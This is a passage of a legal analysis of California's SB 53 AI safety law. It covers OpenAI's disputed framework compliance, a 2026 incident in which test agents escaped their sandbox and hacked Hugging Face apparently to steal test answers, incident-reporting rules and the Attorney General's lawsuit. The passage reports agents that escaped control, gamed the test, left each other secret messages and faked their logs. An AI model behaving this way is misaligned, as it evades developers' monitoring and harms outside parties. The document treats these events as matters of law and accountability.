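SB 53's penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so the law sets no fine if one of them fails to report an incident or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General could perhaps sue such a company under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices.

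Section 22757.12(e) bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The statutory definition of harm can therefore matter even in a case about a company's conduct. If a company falsely claimed that its test environment was secure, the Attorney General would have to show that the claim concerned either a risk large enough to meet California's definition or the company's framework.

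The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects honest mistakes about what a model can do, but it doesn't excuse a breach of the framework. Suppose a framework requires a laboratory trial before release. If a company runs the trial carefully and wrongly announces that its model is below the threshold, the exception probably protects the announcement. But a company that skips the trial has broken its framework, even if its staff sincerely believe the model is harmless.

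### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project became the first to publicly allege that a company had broken the law. It claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

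OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. The framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was trying to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

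The dispute shows the main advantage of enforcing a developer's own promises. OpenAI had already classified the model as High, so nobody needed to estimate whether it could injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A regulator would only have to establish what the framework required and whether OpenAI had done it.

A developer that makes vague commitments in its safety framework has more room to argue that it complied, because SB 53 has no rule for resolving ambiguities in a framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework isn't a contract. The requirement to construe SB 53 liberally applies only to the act itself, not to a company's framework.

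Even on OpenAI's reading, the facts were uncertain. OpenAI told Nolan that its tests and expert judgement had found no long-range autonomy, but it had said that it lacked a definitive way to measure this and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In a lawsuit, the Attorney General would normally have to prove the breach, so uncertain measurements would favour OpenAI unless its framework required it to assume long-range autonomy when in doubt.

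Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it, but can change it as needed. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project based its allegation on the *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI has since published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* as its SB 53 document. If a similar allegation were made today, OpenAI could argue that a promise found only in the *Preparedness Framework* is no longer part of the framework that California can enforce.

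### Was the Hugging Face breach a reportable incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents running on the models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

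SB 53 requires a report only if an event is one of four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No, the known harm is far too small |
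| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The catastrophic harm figures apply directly to only one row, the catastrophic-risk category. A loss of control that broke one person's arm would be reportable. If it instead destroyed $900 million of equipment and hurt nobody, the loss-of-control category wouldn't apply, and the damage would be too small for the catastrophic-risk category.

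That leaves deception. Shortly after the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found it "far from clear" that the breach met them all. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions and using stolen answers. But the agents might instead have simply used every available means to finish the task, and public reports didn't yet show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

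Later evidence makes it easier to argue that the agents' behavior was deception. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR's independent report in late August found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying a log that OpenAI could use to monitor the agents is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than finding an unexpected route to an answer.

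The statute also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than Mission Local implies when it describes the reporting rules as covering events outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company and attack an outside business, so Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met.

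The hardest element is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". One argument for reporting is that the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, a kind of conduct covered by California's definition. However, Arnold and Llerena note that the breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, so the harm was far smaller than the disasters the statute describes.

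A developer would also have to decide how large an increase is material. Suppose it estimated a 0.1% yearly chance of an autonomous attack causing more than $1 billion in damage, then raised the estimate to 0.3% after a breach. The estimated risk has tripled but is still small, and the statute doesn't specify whether the relative or absolute change matters. A developer may therefore have to make the same uncertain forecast for an event that did little harm as it would for a capability threshold.

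California's emergency office has interpreted the reporting requirement narrowly. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR had not yet published its findings about the logs when he spoke. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, also concludes that the breach probably falls below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois.

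Snow's statement wouldn't bind a court, and the Attorney General, not the emergency office, decides whether to sue. But OpenAI could cite the statement as evidence that not reporting was reasonable. The faked logs make the case for a report stronger than it was in July, although it is still uncertain whether the requirement of increased catastrophic risk was met.

The gap is partly deliberate. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly analysis. Yet according to the act's findings, reporting should help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". A report required only after an injury can't give much warning. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the breach because it provided several grounds for requiring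 a report.

Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on how much the government or the public would learn from an incident. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking ability, and security failures would qualify even if nobody had been hurt. They also argue that brief reports are a small burden, so the law could require more of them and keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Companies might then report many minor events, but regulators could narrow the rules once they learned which kinds were uninformative.

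### How New York and the EU treat the same event

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force in July 2026. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena note, so the same doubts will apply there once their laws take effect.

New York's original RAISE Act would have covered the breach more easily. Its "safety incidents" included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Neither had to involve deception. The March 2026 amendments adopted California's narrower list of incidents, which in this respect offset the benefit of New York's lower casualty figure.

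| Rules | Deadline for a first report | Is the breach reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Doubtful; the emergency office said no |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025, since replaced | 72 hours | More likely |
| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The same doubt as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably, within five days |

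The EU Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The breach of Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category, which requires neither an injury nor proof of deception. OpenAI could argue that its unreleased model wasn't yet on the EU market, but that would be harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol.

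If OpenAI discovered its role by 21 July, the EU deadline would have been 26 July at the latest. California's would have been 5 August at the latest, if the breach was reportable there. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The reports also differ in content. On California's form, a company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. IAPS objects that a summary like this would leave policymakers without information they could act on. Reports under the EU Code include more, such as the chain of events, the provider's response and an analysis of the root cause. These details are more useful for preventing a second incident, but a company may not know the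 cause within five days, so it can add information later.

### What is publicly known about reports

California exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports of danger from public records requests, so the public can't use such a request to find out whether a particular developer has reported anything. The Attorney General and the emergency office can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

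Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She also said it was no secret that none of the leading companies had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. A lack of reports could therefore mean that nothing reportable had happened, or that a company had overlooked or hidden something.

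From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. A total of zero would suggest that the definition is too narrow, since several leading companies have disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents. If the total is higher, readers still won't be able to tell from it which companies were involved or whether they reported on time.

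Employees may be a better source. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. For instance, a former OpenAI safety tester could use this protection to report that the company had skipped a test its framework required. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

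### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

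The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance (conduct that endangers or interferes with the public), but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

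Some of Bonta's allegations resemble violations of SB 53. He says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. A breach of SB 53 could also support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful practices. But the older laws let him pursue the same behaviour without showing that the policies were part of OpenAI's statutory framework, or that the agents could have caused harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

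They also offer different remedies. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. An order to monitor agents properly would probably protect the public more than a fine that a leading AI company could easily afford.

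The suit's fines could be smaller or much larger than those under SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026), so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, which is $1 million. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those events as violations, the penalty would be $200,000. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers and counted each as a violation, the penalty would be $250 million.

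OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company also denied obstructing the investigation, saying it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

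A trial could resolve part of that disagreement. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit might lead to court-ordered safeguards, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, might reveal more about the breach. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

Other states have also turned to general laws. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, none of them California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI about possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop similar hacking tests until it could show it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI could face penalties in a later lawsuit if it destroyed the records, even though the letter wasn't a court order.

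Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted that the company had originally opposed the law. The administration's November proposal to cut the reporting deadline to 48 hours would make little difference to a similar breach unless legislators also changed which incidents must be reported.

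### The European AI Office's powers

The European AI Office can act before anyone has been hurt. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and make providers restrict them or withdraw them from the market.

The AI Act allows the Commission to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses a formal request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In a dispute like the one between Bonta and OpenAI over unanswered questions, the Office could therefore seek a penalty for the incomplete answers without first proving that the company's safeguards had failed.

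The Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before sending a formal request. This can resolve a misunderstanding quickly, but as a result early enforcement may leave little public record.

In Europe, the Office can directly challenge a provider that sets a systemic risk tier too high, but it has to show that the provider's reasoning doesn't support its claim that the risk is acceptable. To bring a similar challenge, California's Attorney General would first have to persuade a court that SB 53 sets any minimum standard for thresholds.

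### Audits

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows the limits of a review that a company permits voluntarily. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, study the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

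The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did, but couldn't say whether OpenAI had followed its framework. A conduct case needs that second piece of information, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire outside assessors who could supply it.

Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could compare each promise in a framework with what the company did, and find a missed safeguard before it led to an incident. But if the audit tests only compliance, a company could pass by following a weak framework. To check whether the thresholds can detect a risk of 50 casualties, the auditor would also have to question the risk model.

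California has also begun to add to SB 53. By early October, Governor Newsom had signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards for AI systems and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Attorney General's office needs technical staff to use the information it receives, and Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain of the law firm Jenner & Block.

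### Could federal law displace the state rules?

SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that a valid federal law preempts (overrides) it. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local reported on the breach in September.

According to CBS News, President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge those laws in court, but it can't ordinarily cancel a state statute by itself. The safety accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary, so it doesn't override SB 53 either. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry under its existing powers, but Myrow says such investigations can take years.

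Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Attorney General's Office. He has also joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI models. These positions are compatible because Congress can set a national minimum and let states go further.

SB 53 already lets the emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then comply by following the federal standard, even if it reported only to the federal government. If it failed to meet that standard, it would also violate SB 53, so the Attorney General could still seek a penalty.

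A broader federal law could have a much larger effect, depending on which state laws it overrode. If Congress overrode only rules written for frontier AI, California could no longer enforce SB 53's reporting duty or developers' frameworks. Bonta's current lawsuit might survive, because it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to every kind of business.
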